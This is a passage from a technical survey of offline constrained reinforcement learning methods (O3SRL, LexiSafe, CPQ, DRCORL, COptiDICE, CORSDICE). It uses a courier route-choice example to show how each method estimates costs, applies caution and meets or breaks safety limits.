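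Most no-regret algorithms for a continuous price need an estimate of the policy's cost, so O3SRL chooses from a short list of K prices. It treats this choice as a bandit problem and uses EXP3, which samples a price, observes the value of the game at that price only, and shifts probability towards prices that give low values. After T rounds, the error is of order √(K/T) + 1/K plus the learner's error.

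The proof for this version assumes that the offline learner returns a nearly optimal policy and an unbiased estimate of its value. Producing that estimate is itself off-policy evaluation, so the learner still has to do the evaluation. O3SRL is somewhat protected if the learner is cautious about unfamiliar actions, which FQI is not. The main experiments use TD3+BC, an offline learner that penalises departures from the logged actions and so would discourage an all-C policy.

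The version in the experiments also departs from the theory by making only ten gradient updates between price changes. It returns the last policy instead of the average, because storing every policy would take too much memory. In the courier's game, the last policy is always pure A or pure B. Slow updates may smooth out the alternation between the two in larger problems, but the theorems don't cover that.

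### How much the price cap matters

O3SRL also needs a maximum price. Chemingui and colleagues argue that any positive maximum will do, because a policy that solves the game with some positive price also solves it with a price of 1. This is wrong for the courier. At a price of 1, route B is worth 2.80 and route A is worth 0.99, so the policy player would abandon the mix and send every van by B.

Experiments by Chemingui and colleagues show how much the cap on the price matters. They scale rewards so that the largest is about 0.9 per step, so at a price of 2 a violation cancels out a little more than two steps of the best reward. With a cap of 2, the average cost was 7, 8 and 13 times the limit on three tasks in which a simulated ball, car and drone move in circles. With a cap of 5, it was below a quarter of the limit on all three. A cap of 10 reduced the drone's cost to zero, but its normalised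 reward fell from 0.49 to 0.37. Chemingui and colleagues learned which cap worked by running the policies, which an operator with only a log could not do.

O3SRL, with a cap of 5 and five prices, was tested on eight robot tasks from a standard benchmark, with a limit of 5 violations per episode. It was the only one of nine methods to keep its average cost within the limit on every task, and it had the highest reward among the safe methods on two. BEAR-Lag, an offline learner with a conventional Lagrange multiplier, had costs 7 to 30 times the limit on seven tasks. On seven other tasks with a limit of 10, O3SRL stayed within the limit on six and averaged 1.31 times the limit on the seventh.

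An average cost below the limit can hide unsafe policies. On one drone task, O3SRL had a mean normalised cost of 0.68 over three training runs, against a limit of 1, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Because costs cannot be negative, two runs must have had a cost near zero and the third about twice the limit. Training only once could therefore have produced the unsafe policy.

On the circling drone, adjusting the price with a bandit helped more under a loose cost limit than under a strict one. At a limit of 40, O3SRL earned 0.65, while the best fixed price that met the limit earned 0.52. At a limit of 5, the figures were 0.49 and 0.47. The bandit also saves the operator from having to find the best fixed price by trial.

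The method has another mismatch with its benchmark. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 becomes an allowance of 0.05 per step, which adds up to 5 over 100 steps but 10 over 200. The benchmark instead counts undiscounted violations over the whole episode. O3SRL also never estimates the policy's cost separately, so unlike Le and colleagues' algorithm, it doesn't give the operator a figure to compare with the limit.

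### Training for safety before reward

With a price on cost, a large enough reward can justify any violation. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the objectives in order. It first trains the policy to minimise cost while staying close to the data, then fine-tunes the same network to maximise reward among policies within the limit. If there are several costs, the designer ranks them. A self-driving car might minimise collisions, then traffic offences, and only then seek speed or comfort. The ranking is meant to stop the policy from accepting an extra collision in exchange for fewer traffic offences, as it could with prices.

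With a single cost, the ordering and the price have the same target policy, the one with the highest reward within the limit, but they reach it differently. The safety phase also uses the cost estimates to indicate whether any policy near the data can meet the limit.

Yang and colleagues use implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions by training its critics only on logged ones. The policy then imitates the log, giving each action a weight that grows exponentially as its estimated cost falls. With a weighting strength of 10, the courier's policy would choose route A 96% of the time, compared with 80% in the log. B would fall from 19.5% to 3.5%, and C would rise only from 0.5% to 0.7%. The false cost estimate for C does little harm because the weight multiplies C's small share of the log.

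In the reward phase, Yang and colleagues use the price again, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward when they weight the logged actions. They do this partly to keep the network from forgetting what it learned about safety. They adjust λ by the usual rule, but in the single-cost version they estimate the cost from a random batch of the log, so the estimate measures the behaviour policy's cost rather than the new policy's. The courier's log averages 0.047 incidents per trip, so λ would fall to zero and stay there even if the new policy used B every day. The hurried driver's log averages 0.162, so λ would keep rising even after every van had switched to A. The version for several costs blends the logged cost with a predicted value, which may reduce this problem.

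Yang and colleagues report fewer violations than constrained baselines on simulated tasks. Their safety theorem bounds the cost of the policy at the end of the safety phase, before fine-tuning for reward. They assume that fine-tuning preserves safety, so the bound doesn't apply to the deployed policy. Their single-cost algorithm updates for both cost and reward at every gradient step, instead of finishing one phase before starting the other, so the balance between the two objectives depends on the learning rates and on λ.

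## Cost estimates that err on the high side

No price per incident keeps the courier firm off route C, because the price multiplies an estimated incident rate of zero. The firm could change the estimate instead. *Pessimism* about cost means judging a policy by a value that its true cost is unlikely to exceed. That value is close to the logged average where data is plentiful and far above it where data is thin. The learner then solves

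maximise R(π) subject to U(π) ≤ b

where U(π) is an upper bound that is at least as high as the true cost C(π) with a stated probability, such as 95%. Whenever the bound holds for the policy that the learner picks, that policy is within the limit.

The firm can calculate such a bound for each route. A route with incident rate p has a clean record over five trips with probability (1 − p)⁵. The 95% upper bound for route C is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

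(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

The same method gives 0.018 for A and 0.25 for B. Planning with these three numbers, the firm would send 35% of its vans by B and the rest by A. This mix earns 1.70 per trip, compared with 1.95 for the best mix, and its true incident rate is 0.076.

The bound also protects a firm that has tried many dangerous routes, because a route with only five trips always has a bound of at least 0.45. The bound falls to 0.1 only after 29 clean trips in a row.

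### When the caution is wasted

Suppose route C's true incident rate is 0.05. A firm that knew this would send every van by C and earn 4 per trip, with half as many incidents as it allows. The pessimistic firm sees the same five clean trips, assigns C the same bound of 0.45 and goes on mixing A and B. Even if it knew the exact rates of A and B, it would earn 1.95 per trip, so its caution about C loses it about 2 units of reward per trip. It also never discovers the mistake, because it sends no vans by C.

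Five clean trips are evidence that C is safe, since they have a 77% chance of occurring if the incident rate is 0.05 and an 8% chance if it is 0.40. If the firm initially thought these two rates equally likely, the clean trips would reduce the probability of the dangerous one to 9%. The expected incident rate would then be 0.08, within the limit, and a firm willing to average over its uncertainty would send every van by C. If three in four rarely tried routes were dangerous, the same calculation would give 0.13, and the firm would have to use C less.

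The main argument for the upper bound is that it uses no such prior probabilities, since a firm seldom has a reliable estimate of how many untried routes are dangerous. A firm that does have one gives up reward by using the upper bound, which ignores that estimate.

### Constraints penalized Q-learning, step by step

Counting trips works for three routes, but not for a walking robot, which chooses its torques from a continuous range and almost never repeats an action exactly. Xu and colleagues' method, constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), replaces the count with a learned detector.

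The detector is a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks trained on the logged actions. The encoder maps a state and an action to a normal distribution over a short code, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal, so common actions should end up with a small divergence. CPQ flags an action as out-of-distribution if its divergence is at least d, a threshold the designer sets.

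An idealised encoder would give each route its own region of the code space, sized in proportion to its number of trips. The divergence for a route would be minus the natural logarithm of its share of the logged trips, which is 0.22 for A, 1.63 for B and 5.30 for C. Any d between 1.63 and 5.30 would flag only C. A real encoder is less reliable because it has learned only from logged actions, so its divergence for an unfamiliar action is an extrapolation that training does not force to be large.

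In the first step, CPQ raises the cost estimates of flagged actions. It samples several actions from the current policy in each logged state, keeps the flagged ones, and trains the cost critic to minimise

E[(Q_c(s, a) − c − γQ_c(s′, a′))²] − α E[Q_c(s, ã)]

The first average, over logged transitions, is the usual Bellman error. The second is over the flagged actions ã, and subtracting it raises their estimated cost. The weight α rises while these estimates average less than 1.5 times the cost limit and falls once they average more. If the detector flags nothing, only the Bellman error remains.

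Xu and colleagues also considered a rule that needs no detector, modelled on conservative Q-learning. That offline method, which handles only reward, lowers the estimated value of the policy's actions and raises that of the logged ones. The cost version would raise the estimated cost of every action the policy takes. They rejected it because it would also penalise actions that the log covers well.

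The second step trains the reward critic, with a backup that ignores any future reward from actions judged unsafe:

Q_r(s, a) ← r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ b] · Q_r(s′, a′)

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An action whose cost estimate exceeds the limit therefore gets a value of zero, whether the estimate is high because logged trips went badly or because the detector flagged the action. In the third step, the policy maximises the same product, 1[Q_c ≤ b] · Q_r, in each logged state.

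CPQ uses the cost critic only for this yes-or-no test because the penalty distorts the critic. It raises cost estimates for flagged actions, but also for similar actions that the log covers. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found that updating the policy with a Lagrange multiplier and the distorted critic did not work well.

For the courier firm, 1.5 times the limit is 0.15. CPQ raises C's estimated cost from 0 to about 0.15, so C fails the test. Route B also fails, at 0.20, so the policy sends every van by A and earns 1 per trip instead of 1.95. CPQ tests each action separately, so it cannot find a mix in which A's low cost offsets the higher cost of some trips by B.

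### How far the penalty raises the estimate

Theorem 1 in Xu and colleagues' paper covers problems with finitely many states and actions. Let π_β(a|s) be the share of action a among the logged actions in state s, and ν(a|s) its share among the flagged actions. For one state-action pair with Bellman target y, the part of the objective that depends on the estimate Q is

π_β(a|s)(Q − y)² − α ν(a|s) Q

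Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives

Q = y + (α/2) · ν(a|s)/π_β(a|s)

The penalty raises an action's estimated cost in inverse proportion to the action's share of the log. If C is the only flagged action, the ratio is 1/0.005 = 200, and α = 0.001 raises C's estimated cost from 0 to 0.1. If the detector wrongly flagged only B, the same α would raise B's estimate by just 0.0026, because the estimate must also fit B's 195 trips.

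A raised estimate also enters the targets for earlier steps. After many rounds, the estimates settle at

Q̂_c = Q_c + (α/2)(I − γP)⁻¹[ν/π_β]

where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to another under the policy. Xu and colleagues call an action out-of-distribution if π_β/ν is at most a small number ε, and they look for an α that raises every such action to the limit. Their proof relies on the claim that I − γP has only non-negative entries. This is false, because the entry linking a pair to a different pair that can follow it is −γ times a probability.

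The claim is true of the inverse, which equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, and this is enough to repair the conclusion. The first term of the series is I, and ν/π_β is at least 1/ε for an out-of-distribution action, so the penalty raises each such estimate by at least α/(2ε). Every one of them therefore reaches the limit if

α ≥ 2ε · max(b − Q_c)

that is, if α is at least 2ε times the largest shortfall below the limit. For route C, ε is 0.005 and the shortfall in the estimate is 0.1, which gives the α of 0.001 found above. An estimate exactly at the limit still passes CPQ's test, so in practice the learner has to go a little higher, as the target of 1.5 times the limit ensures.

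The theorem applies only to actions that appear in the log at least once. In a finite table this gap is harmless, because an action with no logged trips has no squared error to limit its estimate, so the penalty can raise it indefinitely. With continuous actions, nearly every action that a network proposes is absent from the log. How far the penalty raises those estimates depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem does not model.

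Overestimates can also accumulate, because the series adds up the penalty over all future steps. If every action a policy takes receives the same penalty and γ = 0.99, the total increase is 100 times the single-step increase. On a long task, adding even a small margin at each backup can make every policy appear to break the limit.

### One limit for every state

The first part of Theorem 2 is that the policy's *estimated* cost ends up at or below the limit in every logged state. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the policy satisfies the constraint. But CPQ adds nothing to the estimates of actions that the detector doesn't flag, and those can be too low. If the designer set d at 6, the idealised detector wouldn't flag route C, the route's estimated cost would stay at 0, and the policy would send every van that way with an estimated cost well within the limit.

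The second part bounds the gap in reward between CPQ's policy and the best safe policy. The bound is at least 4γ/(1 − γ)³ × √((1 − γ)/γ) × √δ, where δ is an upper limit on the critics' squared error. With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying √δ is about 400,000. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no discounted return exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Applying the limit at every state can produce a policy that exceeds it overall, even when all the cost estimates are exact. Suppose every van first crosses a junction where 5% of crossings have an incident. The driver then takes either a quiet road, with no incidents and a reward of 1, or a fast road, with an incident rate of 0.08 and a reward of 3. At the fork, CPQ compares only the cost still to come with the full limit of 0.1. The fast road is under the limit, so the policy takes it, and the whole trip averages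 0.13 incidents (ignoring discounting). The quiet road would have kept the average at 0.05. CPQ's estimate at the junction is over the limit, but the van has no alternative there, and the algorithm never uses that estimate to change the choice at the fork.

The rule can also be too strict. Suppose one van in twenty must divert through a district where the safest road has an incident rate of 0.3. Taking that road adds only 0.015 to the average, but every road in the district fails the test and gets a value of zero. The policy then has no reason to prefer the road with a rate of 0.3 to one with a rate of 0.9. A Lagrange multiplier avoids both problems because it gives cost the same weight in every state, and only the total has to meet the limit.

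Zero is a pessimistic value for reward only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. If the courier firm subtracted 5 from every reward, the routes' ranking by reward would not change, but CPQ would value A at −4 and the rejected routes, B and C, at 0. So it would choose a route it had classified as unsafe. Tasks that penalize time or energy use often have negative rewards, so a designer would need to replace zero with the lowest possible return.

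### Experiments with simulated robots

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, three simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. The cost at each step was the torque applied to the joints, which the designers wanted to keep low to prolong motor life, and the limit on the discounted total cost was 30. Each dataset had two million transitions. Half came from a policy trained to stay within the limit, and half from a policy trained for reward alone, which earned more reward but exceeded the limit.

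There were four baselines. BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to offline learners that stay close to the logged actions. CBPL, adapted here to continuous actions, is Le and colleagues' method, which treats the problem as a game between a policy and a Lagrange multiplier. BC-Safe imitates the safe half of the data, which tests whether the other methods do better than imitation.

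In the learning curves, CPQ earned more reward than the two Lagrangian methods while meeting the cost limit. BEAR-Lagrangian had one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data, and the two rose alternately until the reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, but its curves oscillated for a similar reason. CBPL diverged on all three robots, which Xu and colleagues attribute to large errors in the values of out-of-distribution actions. CPQ also worked with other cost limits, whereas BC-Safe can meet only the limit used to produce its data.

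CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which sometimes flagged actions the log covered and so wrongly raised their estimated cost.

These tasks are fairly easy for a cost critic. Torque is part of the action, so a network can learn the immediate cost as a smooth function of its input and usually predict it well for unfamiliar actions. Route C is harder because its cost is a rare event that the log does not contain.

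### A margin from several critics

CPQ's detector makes an all-or-nothing decision. It raises the estimates of flagged actions and adds no margin to the others, even if they have few logged trips. An *ensemble*, a set of critics trained for the same task, can provide a margin that varies from action to action. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Trade Off Safety*, propose a method of this kind, DRCORL, which they first described in a preprint. According to the preprint by Guo and colleagues, DRCORL trains four cost critics and calculates

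Q_UCB = mean of the critics + 2 × their standard deviation

UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a term from bandit problems. Bandit algorithms usually apply such bounds to reward to encourage exploration, but applying them to cost encourages caution.

DRCORL uses this bound only to decide what to optimise next. It averages the bound over a batch of logged states and the policy's actions in them, then multiplies the average by (1 − γ) times the episode length to convert the discounted cost into an estimate for the whole episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, this factor is 10. If the estimate is more than 20% below the limit, the next update increases reward, and if it is more than 20% above, the next update reduces cost. Both margins shrink to zero during training.

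Between the two margins, DRCORL combines the gradient that increases reward, g_r, with the gradient that reduces cost, g_c. If the angle between them is less than 90°, it averages them. Otherwise, it first removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_c/‖g_c‖²) g_c and g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_c·g_r/‖g_r‖²) g_r

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_c = (−0.5, 1), the corrected gradients are (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.4, 0.7), improves both objectives. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both corrected gradients are zero. This happens to the courier firm when it can use only A and B, because any increase in B's share raises both reward and cost. If nothing else influenced the policy, training would stop when the estimated cost reached 0.08, with 37% of trips by B, and B's share would rise towards 47% only as the margins shrank.

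DRCORL also penalises the policy for straying from the logged actions, using a *diffusion model*. The model learns to remove noise added to the logged actions, and its predictions indicate how to change an action to make it more typical of the log. Generating an action with the diffusion model takes at least ten steps, which is slow for controlling a robot. DRCORL therefore uses it only during training, to help train a simpler policy, a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state. The penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which favours settling on one of the logged behaviours over averaging them. This matters if, for example, half the logged drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, because a policy that averaged their steering would hit it.

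The training objective for DRCORL's cost critics adds a second source of pessimism by raising the estimated cost of the policy's own actions, whether or not the log covers them. Xu and colleagues rejected this rule.

### Whether disagreement measures ignorance

An ensemble's margin is large only where its critics' estimates differ. Suppose the firm trains each critic on a random resample of each route's trips. Any resample of route C's five clean trips is also clean, so every critic estimates C's cost as 0, and the standard deviation is 0. For A and B, the standard deviations would be about 0.004 and 0.03. The ensemble therefore has the smallest margin for the route with the least data.

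The table compares the firm's options using each method's own cost estimates. The ensemble row leaves out DRCORL's regularization towards the logged data, and the CPQ row assumes that the detector flags C.

| Cost estimates | Estimate for C | Vans sent by | Reward per trip | True incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged rates | 0 | C | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Exact 95% bounds | 0.45 | 65% A, 35% B | 1.70 | 0.08 |
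| CPQ | 0.15 | A | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble, mean + 2 standard deviations | 0 | C | 4.00 | 0.40 |

Neural networks also start from different random weights, so they can disagree about actions unlike any in the log, which adds a margin where one is needed. The size of the margin depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the length of training as well as on the data. Networks with the same architecture and data may also extrapolate in the same way. If four critics make independent errors that are equally likely to be too low or too high, all four underestimate the cost one time in sixteen. If they all make the same error, this happens half the time, and no margin is added because the standard deviation of their estimates is zero.

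*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest estimate in an ensemble to decide whether an action is safe at deployment, so one low prediction cannot make a dangerous action pass. It calls this a "deployment-time heuristic" that makes underestimation less likely, which is a fair description of ensemble margins in general. Wu and colleagues' margin for disagreement among critics reduced violations in online training, where new data could correct errors that all the critics shared.

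Gao and colleagues instead correct the underestimation of cost by recording high-cost regions and adding an extra cost there. This correction depends on harm the agent has already experienced. Route C has no recorded incidents, so the firm would have no extra cost to add there.

### DRCORL's results

In the published results, DRCORL's average cost was within the limit on all 11 simulated robot tasks, with normalised costs from 0 to 0.89. On seven tasks it also earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. On the other four, in which robots must keep below a speed threshold, at least one safe baseline earned more. For example, DRCORL earned a normalised reward of 0.68 on the hopping robot, while CAPS, another offline method, earned 0.83 with no violations. On HalfCheetah, DRCORL earned 0.86, while imitating the safe episodes earned 0.94.

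Raising cost estimates can leave a policy unsafe on one task and nearly useless on another. CPQ met the limit on five of the 11 tasks, and on the other six its costs were 3.7 to 28 times the limit. On the four-legged Ant robot it had no violations, but its normalised reward was −1.01, on a scale where 0 is the worst episode in the dataset.

The baselines' results depend on how they were run. In the preprint, the constrained decision transformer, which takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, had a cost of 6.04 times the limit on the Ant task. The preprint had used the transformer's default settings without tuning. In the later results its cost was 0.97 times the limit, which made it safe, and its reward was slightly higher than DRCORL's. DRCORL's figures for that task did not change.

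Guo and colleagues also prove that the excess cost shrinks as the data and the number of training steps grow. Their proof leaves out the pull towards the logged data and assumes data diverse enough for the critics to be accurate under every policy they evaluate. Critics that accurate would make pessimism unnecessary, so the theorem does not explain why the ensemble or the diffusion model should help when data is scarce.

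The preprint's ablation experiments vary the cost limit and how strongly the policy is kept near the logged data. None removes the ensemble, so they don't show how much of DRCORL's safety comes from the upper bound and how much from staying near the data.

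## Reweighting the logged data to match a better policy

Cost critics tend to underestimate the cost of unlogged actions that a new policy prefers. Another family of methods therefore evaluates only logged actions. These methods weight each logged step so that the weighted log resembles the data a better policy would have produced, then estimate that policy's cost from the weighted data.

### The constrained problem as a linear programme

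A policy's *occupancy measure* d(s, a) is the share of discounted time that it spends taking action a in state s:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) [Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The average cost per step under d is 1 − γ times the total discounted cost, so a limit of b on the total becomes a limit of (1 − γ)b on the average. The constrained problem is then

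maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)b

and, for every state s′, Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) T(s′ | s, a)

where p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state, T gives the transition probabilities, and no d(s, a) may be negative. The objective and the constraints are all linear in d, so this is a linear programme.

The *flow constraints* in the last line require the share of time spent in each state to equal the share that starts there plus the share that arrives from other states. Suppose every van starts at a garage and drives to the depot, and γ = 0.9. The garage gets a share of 0.1 and the depot 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Without the flow constraints, the programme could assign all the time to profitable deliveries and none to the drive that makes them possible.

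*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) uses the fact that any d satisfying these constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing each d(s, a) by the total for its state gives that policy. The courier firm has one state, the shares of A, B and C must add up to 1, and the solution with A and B alone is 0.526 for A and 0.474 for B. This solution is already a mix, so there is no need to average over many rounds of a game.

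Unlike constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the linear programme also applies the cost limit to the whole trip. In the earlier example of a junction followed by a fork, CPQ sends every van down the fast road and averages 0.13 incidents. The linear programme sends 62.5% of the vans that way and averages exactly 0.1.

### Weights on logged trips

The firm cannot sample from the new policy's occupancy measure, but it can sample from the log's, d_D. The two are linked by a ratio, the *stationary-distribution correction*:

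w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

The new policy's average cost is then the average of w × c over logged steps, and its average reward is the average of w × r. For the best A/B mix, each trip by A has a weight of 0.526/0.8 = 0.66, and each trip by B has a weight of 0.474/0.195 = 2.43. The 8 incidents on A and 39 on B then count as 5.3 and 94.7, for a total of 100 incidents per 1,000 trips, which is the limit.

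A policy that always takes route C has a weight of 200 on each of the five logged trips on C and zero on the rest, and its estimated cost is 0. Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation*, call the largest such weight the policy's concentrability coefficient. It is 2.43 for the mix and 200 for always taking C, so it shows the danger of C, which the logged costs don't.

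### COptiDICE

Large ratios can therefore serve as a warning, and Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, penalise them. Their method extends *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021), which handled reward only. It subtracts from the reward

α × (average of f(w) over logged steps)

where f is a convex function that equals zero at w = 1. Their experiments on small problems use f(w) = ½(w − 1)². This average is 0.25 for the best A/B mix and 99.5 for always taking C.

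The transition probabilities T are unknown, so COptiDICE introduces a Lagrange multiplier ν(s) for each flow constraint alongside the usual price λ on cost. The multiplier ν(s) acts as an estimate of the state's value. For each logged step, the method calculates

e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s)

which measures how much better the step went than ν predicted, after paying for cost. The best weight then has a closed form:

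w = max(0, 1 + e/α)

Steps that went better than predicted get weights above 1, and steps that fell short by α or more get zero. The learner then only has to find ν and λ, which minimise a single convex function that it can estimate from the log. This calculation doesn't involve a policy, so it never needs the critic's estimate for a next action a′, which could be wrong. If some actions are missing from the log, the method solves a smaller problem with only the logged actions.

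The formula for e should average ν over all possible next states, but a logged step records only one, so the method uses ν at that state instead. Lee and colleagues show that the resulting objective is an upper bound on the correct one, and that the two are equal when transitions are deterministic, as they are in many robot simulations.

The penalty also makes the weights change smoothly with the price. A single set of weights can represent a mix of A and B, whereas the courier's policy in the earlier price game jumped between pure A and pure B. The table shows the exact solution for the firm's log at four values of α.

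| α | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 49% | 51% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 51% | 47% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

For small problems, Lee and colleagues set α to 1/N, where N is the number of logged episodes. For the firm, α is then 0.001, and every van goes by C. A much larger α nearly removes C from the mix, but the estimated cost is at or under the limit in every row, so the firm can't use it to choose α.

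A penalty on ratios also discourages a policy from taking a well-logged action much more often than it was taken in the log. *DexDICE* (2026), which imitates a set of safe demonstrations and a set of high-performing ones, replaces the penalty with a constraint that limits the policy to actions found in the safe data but does not limit how often it takes them. If the courier firm counted incident-free trips as safe data, this constraint would not protect it, because all five trips by C would qualify.

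### An upper bound from the worst reweighting

Lee and colleagues found that limiting the weighted cost alone often led to violations, so COptiDICE limits an upper bound instead. The method imagines that the true distribution of the data differs a little from the log and calculates the highest cost that this could produce. It maximises the average of w × c over all distributions p̃ of logged samples that satisfy

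KL(p̃ ‖ d_D) ≤ ε

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ε sets the amount of caution. The reweighted data must also satisfy the flow constraints.

This maximisation reduces to minimising

τ log E[exp(z/τ)] + τε, with z = w(c + γχ(s′) − χ(s)) + (1 − γ)χ(s₀)

over a number τ ≥ 0 and a function χ of the state. The average E is over logged samples, and s₀ is a starting state. In the worst case, each sample's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(z/τ), so costly steps that already have large weights count for more.

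The small experiments set ε to 0.1/N. With 1,000 trips, this raises the estimated cost of the courier's A/B mix from 0.100 to about 0.106, so the firm would cut B's share from 47% to 44%. The increase is less than half a standard error, roughly the margin of a one-sided 67% confidence bound. A 95% bound would need an ε about 13 times as large.

No value of ε helps with route C. The calculation can only reweight logged trips, and none of those by C had an incident, so the upper bound on the cost of always taking C is zero. Resampled ensembles failed on this route for the same reason.

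The idea comes from CoinDICE, an earlier method for calculating confidence intervals. CoinDICE recalculates the ratios for each reweighting, while COptiDICE keeps them fixed, which avoids a computationally demanding inner optimisation. The proof that CoinDICE's bound holds with a chosen probability for large samples does not automatically apply when the ratios are fixed.

### The 2022 experiments

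Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 random problems, each with 50 states and four actions, and set a limit of 0.1 on the average cost per step. One action always had zero cost, so a safe policy existed. The logs had between 10 and 2,000 episodes, from a behaviour policy with an average cost of either 0.09 or 0.11.

With the safer logs, solving the linear programme on estimated transition probabilities produced policies that severely violated the limit when data was scarce. COptiDICE kept to the limit more strictly than the other methods, and earned more reward than both the linear programme and a constrained version of an existing offline method. With the 0.11 logs, every baseline severely violated the limit. Only COptiDICE with its upper bound generally met it, though it lost some reward on the smallest logs. The 0.11 logs exceeded the limit by only 10%, so they were a much milder test than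 the hurried driver's log, which exceeds the firm's limit by 62%.

When the logs contained only one action in each state, none of the methods tested could improve on the behaviour policy, because reweighting works by favouring some logged actions over others in the same state.

The larger tests simulated balancing a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. The limits allowed violations on 10% of steps for the first two tasks and 30% for the others. The logs had 1,000 or 5,000 episodes, 80% of them within the limit. Imitating the log was generally safe but collected little reward. COptiDICE without the upper bound frequently broke the limit, while the full version was more reliable and collected significantly more reward than imitation. On the two-legged walker, it also did better than the baselines when only half or a fifth of the episodes were safe.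 Lee and colleagues plot these results as averages over five runs, and they tried three values of α for each task.

COptiDICE did less well in later tests. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) ran it on 38 benchmark tasks in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and its average cost exceeded the limit on 25 of them.

### Weights that leave out the states

COptiDICE's flow constraints hold only as well as a neural network can learn ν. Kim and colleagues examine a popular change, called a *semi-gradient*, that makes this training more stable. When updating ν, the learner holds the next state's value fixed as a target, as ordinary critics do, and replaces the true starting states with states from the log. Methods with this change perform well when reward is the only objective.

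Kim and colleagues prove that, after the change, the weights correct for how often the policy takes each action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state. Suppose 10% of the logged vans drive through the town centre, where 30% have an incident, and the rest take a ring road with no incidents. The new policy sends every van through the centre. The decision to enter the centre has a weight of 10, but the driver has no choices to make after that, so the step with the incident has a weight of 1. The estimated cost is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 incidents per trip, while the true cost is 0.3.

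A Lagrange multiplier that relies on such estimates may stay low while the policy exceeds the limit. Kim and colleagues found that simply combining semi-gradient training with a cost constraint failed completely to meet the limit. Their fix, CORSDICE, solves another convex problem to find the missing ratio for each state, which is 10 for the town centre, and multiplies the two ratios. The convex problem needs an average, which an extra network estimates because using a single logged sample would introduce bias.

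In estimates of the total reward of learned policies on three simulated robots, the uncorrected weights had typical errors of 91, 88 and 112, and the corrected weights had errors of 21, 26 and 9. DualDICE, an established estimator, had errors of 58, 163 and 21.

CORSDICE's average cost was within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, reaching at most 0.99 times the limit. It uses a plain estimate of cost rather than an upper bound, so much of COptiDICE's trouble on these tasks probably came from poor weights and training rather than too little caution. But better ratios can't make up for missing evidence, and the estimated cost of route C is still zero with a state ratio of 1 and an action ratio of 200.

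### From weights to a policy

A van driver needs a rule for choosing a route, and weights on past trips are not yet such a rule. With a few states and actions, the firm can multiply the weights by the logged shares and normalise. For continuous actions, COptiDICE uses *weighted behaviour cloning*, which counts each logged action in proportion to its weight:

maximise the average of w(s, a) log π(a | s) over logged steps

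The method applies the cost constraint to the weights but doesn't check it again after cloning. If the cloned policy sends 52% of vans by B instead of 47%, the true cost is 0.109, but the estimate is still 0.1. In a longer task, small differences in actions can also lead to states that are rare in the weighted data.

Kim and colleagues point out that COptiDICE's family of methods can assign zero weight to every logged action in a state that the optimal policy should never visit. Cloning then learns nothing about what to do in that state, so a robot that reaches it by accident has no trained response. Semi-gradient weights are always positive for at least one action in each state, which may partly explain their success.

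Ko and colleagues show that cloning can fail even when the weights lead to an optimal policy. Their example has two states, and the choice of action affects the reward in only one of them. The learner must choose between two policies, with average rewards of 1/2 and 1/14. With unlimited data, cloning would select the better policy, but the learned weights give the two nearly equal scores. Random variation in the number of samples from each state then makes cloning select the worse policy with a probability of at least 1/4, for a log of any size.

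The example is contrived because the weights change with the size of the log to preserve the near-tie. A policy network flexible enough to fit each state separately would avoid the problem. But real policy networks share parameters across states, so a poor fit in an unimportant state can reduce accuracy in an important one.

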